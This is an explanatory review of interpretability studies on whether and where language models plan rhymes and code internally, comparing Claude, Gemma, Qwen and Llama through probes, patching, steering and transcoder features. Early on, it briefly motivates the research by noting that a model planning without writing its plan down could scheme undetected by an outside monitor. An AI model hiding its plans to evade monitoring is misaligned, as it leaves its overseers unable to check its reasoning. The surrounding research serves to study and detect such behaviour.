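# How architecture, scale and training data may change where and how language models plan

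## What internal planning is and how researchers test for it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure doesn't require a model to choose a word before reaching its place in the text, but some kinds of writing seem to call for it. The second line of a rhyming couplet, for example, has to end on a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense in context, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until the final word will often find that no good word fits. Several research groups asked in 2025 and 2026 whether language models look ahead in such cases, and whether they all do so in the same way.

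A language model plans internally when its hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) represent a later word or goal, cause the model to write it, and shape the preceding words to lead to it. Researchers also call this latent or implicit planning. In explicit planning, the model writes out its plan as text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that internal planning is worth studying for safety because a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting an outside monitor.

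*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares planning with improvisation as explanations for how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the last word, choosing one that fits both the sound and the meaning. A model that plans has candidate rhyme words active before the line begins and composes the line to reach one of them. Both processes can produce the same couplet, so the output alone can't show which one the model used.

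### Where in the model to look

One couplet serves as the example throughout. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave their models the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and they offer "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as an example of a good second line. They also prepared a version of the first line that ends in "fear" instead of "fright". Only that word changes, so any difference in how the model continues must come from it.

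The model splits the line into a sequence of tokens, and each token's place in the sequence is its position. A stack of layers, 62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B, builds up a long vector of numbers at each position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, describes it as the running sum of the layers' outputs and the main channel that carries information between layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, first through attention heads, which move information only from earlier positions to later ones, and then through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

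The model could plausibly store information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line, "fright", or at the line break after it, the final token before the second line starts. The line-break token is the same whether the line ends in "fright" or "fear", so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier positions through attention heads. When the model later produces the rhyming word, its heads can read that information from the line break or directly from "fright". A planning site is a position and layer where replacing the activation changes the later word.

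### Four tests, tried on the couplet

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Ma and Rui used a linear probe, which multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and converts the result into probabilities over the vocabulary. They trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others. For the "fright" line, such a probe would take the vector at the line break and try to predict the word that the model later uses to end the second line, "night". If it succeeds on lines that were not in its training data, the vector contains information about the coming rhyme.

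A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. An attention head at the line break may routinely attend to "fright" and copy some of its sound, even if no later computation uses it. The probe would still score well, because a classifier that can recover the sound "-ight" has a fair chance of guessing "night". Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the general point with a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, even though counting doesn't require planning.

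They also tested this by giving models the opening sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict from the activations at the prompt's last token which of four common animals the model would name. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The probe had detected real information, but that information had little effect on the choice of animal, at least at that position.

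They instead used activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the couplet's "fear" line and saves the activation at one position and layer. She then runs the model on the "fright" line, replaces the activation at the same position and layer with the saved one, and lets the model finish the couplet. Ma and Rui count how often the ending rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright". In one of their examples, with the last word patched in layer 1, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear" as the second line.

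A patch might also change the output simply by damaging the model, so they ran two controls. One overwrote the same activation with zeros, and the other replaced it with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced "fear" rhymes at a rate much above zero. The real patch on the last word, at the best layer, produced them in 90% of samples for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and 96% for Gemma 3 27B, so it was the content of the activation that changed the rhyme.

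A successful patch therefore shows that changing an activation changes the output, which a probe cannot show. How much it shows about planning depends on where the researcher applies it. In an early layer, the activation at "fright" mostly encodes the word itself, so swapping it for the activation at "fear" is close to editing the prompt. Even a model that improvises its rhymes must use the first line's last word at some point, so this patch could work without any planning. A patch that works at the line break is stronger evidence because "fright" does not appear at that position. A failed patch does not rule out planning, since the model may keep the same information at several positions, so that overwriting one changes little. Ma and Rui also caution that an inserted activation may influence the output even if the model does not normally rely on that location.

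A steering vector makes the same kind of intervention with an average in place of a single saved activation. To steer the couplet from "-ight" to "-ear", the researcher collects many first lines that end in words like "bright" and "sight", and many that end in words like "near" and "clear". She takes the mean activation of each group at one layer and position and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{-ear}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ight}}$$

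She then adds a multiple of *v* to the activation at that spot while the model works on the "fright" line. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from 85 lines per rhyme family and applied them at a single token. They multiplied the vectors by 1.5 because they found that slightly larger vectors had a more consistent effect.

Averaging removes most of what is particular to one line, such as its mood or subject, and leaves what the rhyming lines have in common. A vector that works across new lines is therefore evidence that the model represents the rhyme sound in a regular way and that this representation affects the ending. It is not evidence that the model had already chosen the word "night", since "light" or "sight" would fit the same vector. Maar and colleagues' headline scores also involve a selection effect, because for each pair of rhyme families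 they kept the layer and position where steering worked best. The scores show that an effective site exists, but identifying that site requires their separate breakdown by position. Steering also needs more data than patching. Ma and Rui needed 1,000 runs of the model to compute their steering vectors, compared with five pairs of prompts for the patches. They used steering only as a cross-check, and its results agreed with those from patching.

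Transcoder features are the most detailed tool and the most expensive. The activations inside a feed-forward layer are hard to interpret because each number takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate the feed-forward layer by way of a much longer vector, nearly all of whose entries are zero on any given text:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

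Here *h* is the input to the feed-forward layer, $\hat{h}'$ is the transcoder's approximation of the layer's output, *f* is a simple activation function, and each entry of *z* is a feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features for each layer of a Qwen3 model. Ideally each feature responds to a single concept, so a researcher can check whether a feature for "night" is active at the line break after "fright". She can then set that feature to zero or a negative value and see whether the rhyme changes, and whether the words before it, "dawn would end the", change too. If both change, the feature was influencing the words that lead up to the rhyme.

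The same features let researchers draw a graph of which feature activates which. Because the transcoder is an imperfect copy of the original model, Lindsey and colleagues treat these graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it misses any effect of a feature on where the heads attend. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These limitations matter most when researchers find no evidence of a plan. If they find no "night" feature at the line break, the model may have no plan, or the transcoder may have failed to learn that feature. Expense also limits comparisons between models. Maar and colleagues point out that training the variant Lindsey's group used takes days on an expensive graphics processor, even for one model of modest size.

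### What counts as planning

The studies use at least four definitions of planning. The three in the table differ most in their criteria for the words between the site and the rhyme.

| Definition | What must hold for the later word | What must hold for the words in between | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | An internal representation causes the model to write a specific token or concept, at least two tokens ahead | The same representation causes the model to write a context that licenses that token or concept | Suppress or amplify transcoder features |
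| Maar and colleagues ("successful" planning) | A representation at an earlier position encodes properties of the goal word and has a causal effect on it | Use of that representation yields words that make the goal word more likely | Steer the rhyme, then regenerate the last word without the first line |
| Ma and Rui | Weaker notion: a probe decodes the rhyme word much better at this position than at others. Stricter notion: replacing the activation redirects the rhyme | No condition | Probe for the weaker notion, patch for the stricter one |

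Forward planning is the effect of an early representation on a specific later word, and backward planning is its effect on the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen show why both are needed with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas". If a researcher removes that representation and the model no longer writes "Austin", the condition for forward planning is met. Backward planning would also require the representation to have caused the model to write "is", the one word in between. This is unlikely, because "is" can be predicted without knowing the capital of Texas. The model would have retrieved the answer early without needing to choose the words before it to fit. In a sentence that continues "is an accountant", however, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun, so a representation of "accountant" that makes the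 model write "an" does meet the condition for backward planning.

Couplets fall somewhere between these cases. "And hoped that dawn would end the" leads so naturally to "night" that most readers could supply the word without seeing the first line. Maar and colleagues measure this effect by taking a second line that the model has written, deleting its last word, hiding the first line, and asking the model to finish. If the earlier words in the line were chosen to lead to the rhyme, the model should supply a word with the right sound more often than chance, which they estimate from how often words from other rhyme families appear. A single line would prove little, since a sentence about fright may mention dawn and night because of its meaning rather than to set up a rhyme. They therefore repeat the measurement on lines written while the model is steered towards a different rhyme. If these lines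 lead to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines lead to the old one, steering has changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen use a harder test on their couplets. They steer the model towards a new rhyme, then remove the last word from both the second line it wrote under steering and the one it wrote originally. If the model plans backward, it should reach the new rhyme more often from the steered line. Both groups use the term "backward planning", but the other group compares a line's ending with chance, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

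Ma and Rui require less than either. Their stricter notion, the causally active planning site, concerns only the rhyme at the end. A patch at the line break that changed "dawn would end the night" to "dawn would end the year" would count as a success, even though all the earlier words stayed the same. Their result is best read as evidence about forward planning and about where the rhyme is stored. The definition suits that purpose because it ties the claim to one position and one layer.

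*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives a fourth, stricter definition. The test starts with a sparse feature, similar to a transcoder's, at a position before the planned word. That word must be among the tokens the feature most directly promotes. The researchers then subtract the feature and let the model continue writing from there. Suppose a "night" feature is active at the line break, and the model is about to write "dawn would end the night". To count as planning, subtracting the feature must make the model replace "dawn", change at least one of the words "would end the", and drop "night" from the output. If a feature affects "night" only at the position just before it, the rule counts this as improvisation. The rule is unlikely to produce false positives, but it can miss a plan spread over many features. Nainani and colleagues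 reduce this risk by subtracting whole clusters of features that promote the same word.

The term "planning site" has also caused confusion. In a single-author preprint, Jacopin first reported that he had reproduced the planning site of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. His site was the final token of the prompt, immediately before the word whose probability he measured. He corrected the claim in July 2026, after further experiments showed that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. He now calls his position a commitment site. No words come between this site and the rhyme, so there are none for backward planning to influence.

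### What differs between two models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning* also gives a reason to compare models. When Gemma 2 2B handled a rhyme differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nainani and colleagues remarked that such differences are to be expected when models vary in architecture, scale and training data. They did not test which of the three was responsible, and their effects are hard to separate.

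Architecture is the design of the network, including the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, the arrangement of the attention heads, and whether the network is a standard transformer. Scale is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training data means the content and amount of the text the model learned from. Training on this text produces a base model, which developers usually train further on examples of following instructions. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture and size, so they allow one of the cleaner comparisons, but only for the effect of the extra training.

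Scale and architecture overlap because developers make a model bigger by adding layers and widening the stream. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a stream 2,048 numbers wide, while Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Hanna and Ameisen stayed within one model family, Qwen3, to study size with as little else changing as possible. A family is a set of models that one developer releases together and that share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and most design choices. Models from different families can differ in much more than size, as the specifications that Ma and Rui list for their largest models show.

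| | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 62 | 80 |
| Width of the residual stream | 5,120 | 5,376 | 8,192 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 151,936 | 262,208 | 128,256 |
| Comma and line break after "fright" | One token | Two tokens | One token |

The last row is directly relevant to the couplet because the models tokenize the line break differently. It is a separate token in Gemma 3, but Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine it with the comma, so "the line break" is not quite the same place in all three. The tokenizers also treat the rhyme words differently. Across all the first lines that Maar and colleagues used to build and test their vectors, 67% of the distinct rhyming words are single tokens for Gemma 3, against 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen3. They repeated their main measurements using only words that are single tokens in every model and found no substantial change,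 so the difference in rhyme words is unlikely to explain their results. This check does not rule out an effect from the difference in line breaks.

Each developer also chooses its own training text, so models from different families differ in architecture, data and tokenizer, and usually in size. Any of these differences could be a confound that explains a result equally well. Findings vary across studies. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in all 23 models they tried. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in Qwen3 increased with size but rarely extended far ahead. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, and they leave open whether its architecture or its training explains the difference.

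## Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B on the same rhyming task

Interest in the line break as a planning site began in March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded that it had planned "rabbit" before it began the line. Five months later, Nainani and colleagues gave the same prompt to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and concluded that it had improvised.

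### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation in Claude as well, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit". To check, they traced backwards from the output "rabbit" to the features that had promoted it, using a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers.

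The trace led to the line break after the first line. Features active on "it", the last word of that line, activate a group of features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". This group activates features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features at the line break promote "rabbit" at the last position of the second line. The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

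Because such a graph describes the transcoder's copy of the model, the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound at the line break, or injecting different ones, strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. They then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting one for "green". The "green" feature came from a separate poem and responds to the word in many contexts, even when misspelt. The intervention changed the ending only when applied at the line break.

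Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the candidate words influence the rest of the line. A second graph, traced back from the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that activate before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". Nainani and colleagues give the example of "like a starving rabbit" becoming "a powerful habit". This is backward planning, since a representation of the last word changed the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, drawing 500 samples per experiment, the sentence structure changed too.

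In the broadest test, "rabbit" and "green" were injected at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. That would be 35 of 50 if each poem received each word once. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model normally wrote a line ending in "the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

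Neither injected word rhymes with "light". The model gave up the rhyme and still composed a sensible line leading to the new word, so features at the line break can clearly direct a whole line. How often they do so without intervention is less certain. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or Claude may not always plan. The 70% may also include some lines that end on a related word instead of the injected one, because one "rabbit" injection presented as a success ends on "hare".

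They did not test the other candidate site, "it", the last word of the first line. The test at each token moved features for planned words around the prompt but left the sound information already on "it" unchanged. They report no experiment that suppresses those sound features or replaces the activation there. Claude may therefore also read the rhyme directly from the first line at the end of the second. This matters for the comparison because Ma and Rui found that most open models depend on the last word of the first line throughout the second.

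Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run the missing experiment because they don't have access to Claude's activations. Jacopin points out that the model, its weights and the interpretability tools were all proprietary, and he regards the finding as a single-lab observation until others reproduce it on independently trained models. Anthropic has since used circuit tracing on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and released open tools that let outsiders apply a similar method to models other than Claude.

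### Later Claude models

Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models trained together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, and researchers read the text as an explanation of the original activation.

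At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such explanations can contain invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which an autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B was started on entirely implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a truthful explanation, and the case for planning in Opus 4.6 depends on what happened when the researchers intervened.

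They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited texts into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's own activation *h* at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \,\|h\|\, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the size of *h*. When α was 0.5 or higher, lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One steered line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers reported a success rate of only about half, and some outputs were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

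Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation at the line break outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku this consistently produced "mouse", which supports the original finding with a second method, though one from the same company. It had no effect on Opus 4.6. For Haiku they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the mechanism, but they had no such guide for Opus 4.6, so the difference doesn't establish that the newer model relies less on the line break. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may have reconstructed it poorly.

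Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same second line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. If so, "rabbit" at the line break could be a memorized ending instead of one the model selected for its rhyme. An unpublished couplet would avoid this problem. Outsiders can look for similar signs in other models using Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which offers a poetry demonstration with autoencoders for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

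In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* added an example with a different first line, "The soldier marched into the night". The work uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless it names another model, and it names none for this couplet. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model write that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers measure how a small change at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average over positions and a thousand texts:

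$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying this matrix by the one the model uses to score its output tokens gives one direction per token.

At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the activation's "fight" and "light" components and left the rest unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light", with "coming" changed to "morning" to fit the new ending. Since "light" also rhymes with "night", this intervention replaced one workable ending with another, unlike the injections of "green" and "mouse".

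The result is a good example of backward planning, but it doesn't show where the plan is stored, because the researchers made the exchange at every token position, including the one immediately before "coming". The "light" direction might have made "morning" more likely there simply because the two words often occur together, without any plan carried forward from the line break. Making the exchange only at the line break would distinguish between these explanations.

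### How Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan in Gemma

Gemma 2 2B is small and open enough for outsiders to examine in detail. Nainani and colleagues took their features from sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a set of activations from a small number of active features. They used one autoencoder, with 16,384 features, for the feed-forward output of each of the model's 26 layers.

They apply their strict rule for planning as two tests. For the first, future-token encoding, they multiply the direction a feature adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix to score every token, then check whether a later word is among the highest-scoring. The second, precursor influence, is the subtraction test, in which both the planned word and the words leading to it must change.

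The researchers label each case as planning, improvisation or "can't say". They use "can't say" when the planned word already appears in the prompt or when the subtraction makes the model write nonsense, and they leave these cases out of their counts.

Testing every feature at every position would be impractical. For a prompt of 100 tokens there are more than 40 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, which appears to be an arithmetic slip). The pipeline reduces the work in stages:

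1. For a given predicted token, find the smallest set of features that preserves at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. Keep the features that promote a word appearing later in the output. Group those that share a layer, a position and a target word, which gives clusters of about 50.
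3. Subtract each cluster at several strengths, let the model continue, and check for precursor influence.
4. For each cluster that passes, work backwards to the earliest position where the subtraction still removes the planned word.
5. Test the remaining features at the position just before the later word, to identify improvisation.

The experiments took 250 hours of computing on graphics processors, nearly all of it for the subtraction tests.

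### Gemma's answer to the carrot line

The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on the predictions leading up to the rhyme and found nothing that passed both tests. They then manually examined the roughly 26,000 features involved in predicting "habit". One group of features responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final position, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words.

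One working hypothesis is that Gemma 2 2B improvises, combining cues from sound and meaning at the last moment to select the rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this mechanism in Claude.

Jacopin later obtained a compatible result with transcoders on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. In his main example, the third line of a four-line poem ends in "about". He suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when he injected it at the final position and stayed near 0.00000005 when he injected it anywhere else. In 70% of 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, the effect was greatest at the final position. His later correction about the line break rests on experiments that he leaves for a separate report.

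The two studies agree on where the rhyme features matter in Gemma, although Jacopin used the base model and Nainani's team report the poem result only for the instruction-tuned one. Their prompts also differed. Base Gemma never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet, so it might not have rhymed at all on the short prompt that Nainani's team used.

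The negative result warrants caution because it concerns only one couplet. Even in Claude, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems, so a single failure to find a plan would not be surprising if Gemma planned equally often. The researchers also used ready-made autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope collection. These were trained on the base model's activations and may not fully match the instruction-tuned model to which the researchers applied them.

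The autoencoders cover only the outputs of feed-forward layers, so the pipeline could fail to detect the plan if one attention head copied information about the rhyme to the line break and a later head read it from there. Missing features are a less convincing explanation, because the autoencoders did contain features for "habit", at least in the layers where those features appeared at the end of the line.

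### Planning in code, before and after instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues did find planning in Gemma when they applied the same pipeline to code, so the negative result on the couplet was not inevitable. They used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short Python tasks with tests for checking the answers. They analysed the first 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

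One task is to sort a list of pairs by their second values. The model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Just before it writes the comma after `marks`, a feature already promotes the "1" that comes eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature makes the model close the bracket instead, and the program fails its tests. The comma is useful only if an instruction about how to sort follows, much as "an" is appropriate only before certain nouns.

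Another example casts doubt on the method. The task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model answers with the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The researchers trace a plan for the "2" to the first layer at the word "find". Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "find" would be the same whatever the sentence went on to request, and it cannot contain a plan for a formula about tetrahedral numbers.

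Suppressing the feature nevertheless made the model abandon the formula, so the feature passed both tests. It most likely matters for some other reason and happens to promote "2" as well. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that some features passed with only one relevant token among the ten they promoted most strongly. The model may still plan the "2" at a later position, but the rule can produce false positives, which makes the count of 13 planning tasks less certain.

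They next compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, expecting the extra training to strengthen planning. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. They ran the pipeline on the base model and found that it often planned too. They also describe two ways its plans went wrong.

On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula. Suppressing the minus sign features led it to write the correct one. When the task was to form the largest number from a list of digits, the instruction-tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model moved towards writing "max" and never sorted them. Suppressing the instruction-tuned model's plan to sort made it fail in the same way.

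Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists, by helping the model choose between plans or select the right target. Comparing two versions of one model is much better controlled than comparing Gemma with Claude, but the difference in scores is still hard to interpret. The researchers selected tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, which guaranteed its perfect score, and the planning tasks may simply be harder. They don't report how many of the 13 tasks showed planning in the base model. Their explanation is plausible for code, but they did not test whether instruction tuning affects planning for rhyme.

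### Why the difference has no single explanation

The studies of the carrot couplet differ in their methods as well as their models.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google |
| Parameters | Not public | About 2 billion |
| Tool | Transcoder spanning all layers | Separate sparse autoencoder for each layer |
| Number of features | 30 million | About 426,000 |
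| Ending of the second line | "a starving rabbit" | "a crunchy habit" |
| Where rhyme-word features affected the ending | Line break | Final position before the rhyme |

If both findings are right, a model can produce a good rhyme for this line with or without planning it, so a good rhyme doesn't show whether the model planned. The findings also count against the idea that all transformer language models handle rhyme the same way.

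It isn't clear why Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B differ. Scale is an obvious possible reason, and Hanna and Ameisen's later work on Qwen3 supports it within one model family. But Claude and Gemma also differ in architecture, training text and later training. One may have been trained on much more verse than the other. Jacopin found that putting the rhyming words in HTML bold tags raised Gemma's rhyme rate from 78% to 81%, a small hint that web poetry had influenced it. This change is only weak evidence about how Gemma chooses its rhymes, and there is no comparable measurement for Claude.

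Even the contrast between the two models is provisional, because they were studied with different tools. Anthropic could test it by applying the same features and interventions to both models over many new couplets. Nainani and colleagues planned to extend their pipeline to larger Gemma models, which would vary size while keeping the developer constant. Maar and colleagues instead chose steering vectors, which take little enough compute to use on many open models and do not require a new set of features for each one.

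## Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Lindsey and colleagues had used an expensive method to study rhyme planning in one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues wanted to know whether such planning was common among language models. They used steering vectors instead of transcoders, which let them test 23 open models. The project's page on Manifund, a platform where donors fund research, gives the computing cost as 600 to 800 dollars. In the abstract of their January 2026 paper, they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters.

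### The models and the rhymes

The models are Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The researchers treat the two Llama versions as one family. The models range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size, except Qwen3 32B, which had no open base version.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, and the researchers used 85 to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. They checked the 85 by hand and replaced those with the wrong rhyme. In some families too many lines ended in the same word, so they had Claude write a new set with five lines for each of 17 words, and the balanced sets gave better vectors.

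They then formed 20 ordered pairs of rhyme families, such as -ing to -air, with each family as the starting point twice and the target twice. For each pair, they multiplied the difference between the two families' mean activations by 1.5 and added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which gave 1,000 couplets per rhyme family without steering and 1,000 per pair with steering.

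In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the target rhyme with steering about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest models at rhyming, did so much less often.

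The method can also work with fewer than 85 lines per family. In tests on Gemma 3, a few examples, or even a single pair, were enough to steer the most capable models, and more examples mainly helped the weaker ones. This weakens Ma and Rui's objection that steering takes far more data than patching, at least for large models.

### Regenerating the last word

A changed rhyme shows that the vector affected the end of the line. To find out whether the rest of the line had changed to fit the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test. They deleted the last word of the model's second line and had the model replace it without seeing the first line.

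For the steered line about the bird's wing, the model would get only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". "Light" is an obvious way to finish, so the earlier words in this line lead to its rhyme. "Soaring above where true joy will" leads less clearly to "sing", though a model might still produce that word fairly often.

Every model scored above chance on ordinary lines. Under steering, the models returned to the new rhyme nearly as often as they had to the old one on ordinary lines. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close when broken down by rhyme family.

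### How early the rhyme affects the line

Regeneration scores the line as a whole. To see which words the rhyme affects, the researchers gave each model the couplets it had written without steering and recorded its predictions at every token of the second line, with and without the vector. Because the text is the same both times, any difference in predictions comes from the vector.

One measure is the share of tokens at which the most likely next token changes. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

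$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

*P* is the model's ordinary distribution over the next token *w*, and *Q* is its distribution under steering. The researchers count the tokens at which the divergence is greater than 1. They also record where in the line each kind of change first occurs, as the percentage of the line's tokens that come after it. A high percentage means the planned rhyme begins to affect the wording early.

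In an example from Gemma 3 27B, steering the rhyme from -ee to -ight changed the most likely next token after "Now", the first word of the line, from "it" to "all". The divergence was below 1 there but had passed 1 by the comma later in the line, where steering again changed the most likely token.

Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally had more affected tokens, but the point at which the effect first appeared differed much less between sizes. Among lines that rhymed reliably, those with an earlier effect did not rhyme better, and some models wrote a suitable rhyme word before the line's natural end. The KL scores need careful interpretation because the base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high scores that the other measures did not match.

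### Size, instruction tuning and the tokenizer

Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions. The planning scores followed the same pattern. The 23 models include 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions from several families, whereas the study of code in Gemma 2 2B had only one pair.

It is less clear that instruction tuning improves planning itself. Base models may have scored lower only because they attempted rhymes less often. A base model hasn't been trained to treat "A rhyming couplet:" as a request, and if it writes an unrhymed line, its planning score falls too. All the planning measures rose and fell with rhyming ability, and they agreed with each other less when Maar and colleagues looked only at cases where the model rhymed reliably. At least some of the gain from tuning and from size probably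 comes from models attempting the rhyme more often.

Size also doesn't predict which models rhyme better across different families. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters, and better than the base Llama and Qwen models. The cause could be Google's training text, Gemma's design, its later training or its tokenizer. The researchers could partly check the tokenizer's role.

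| Family | Tokens in the vocabulary | Rhyme words that are a single token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 51% |

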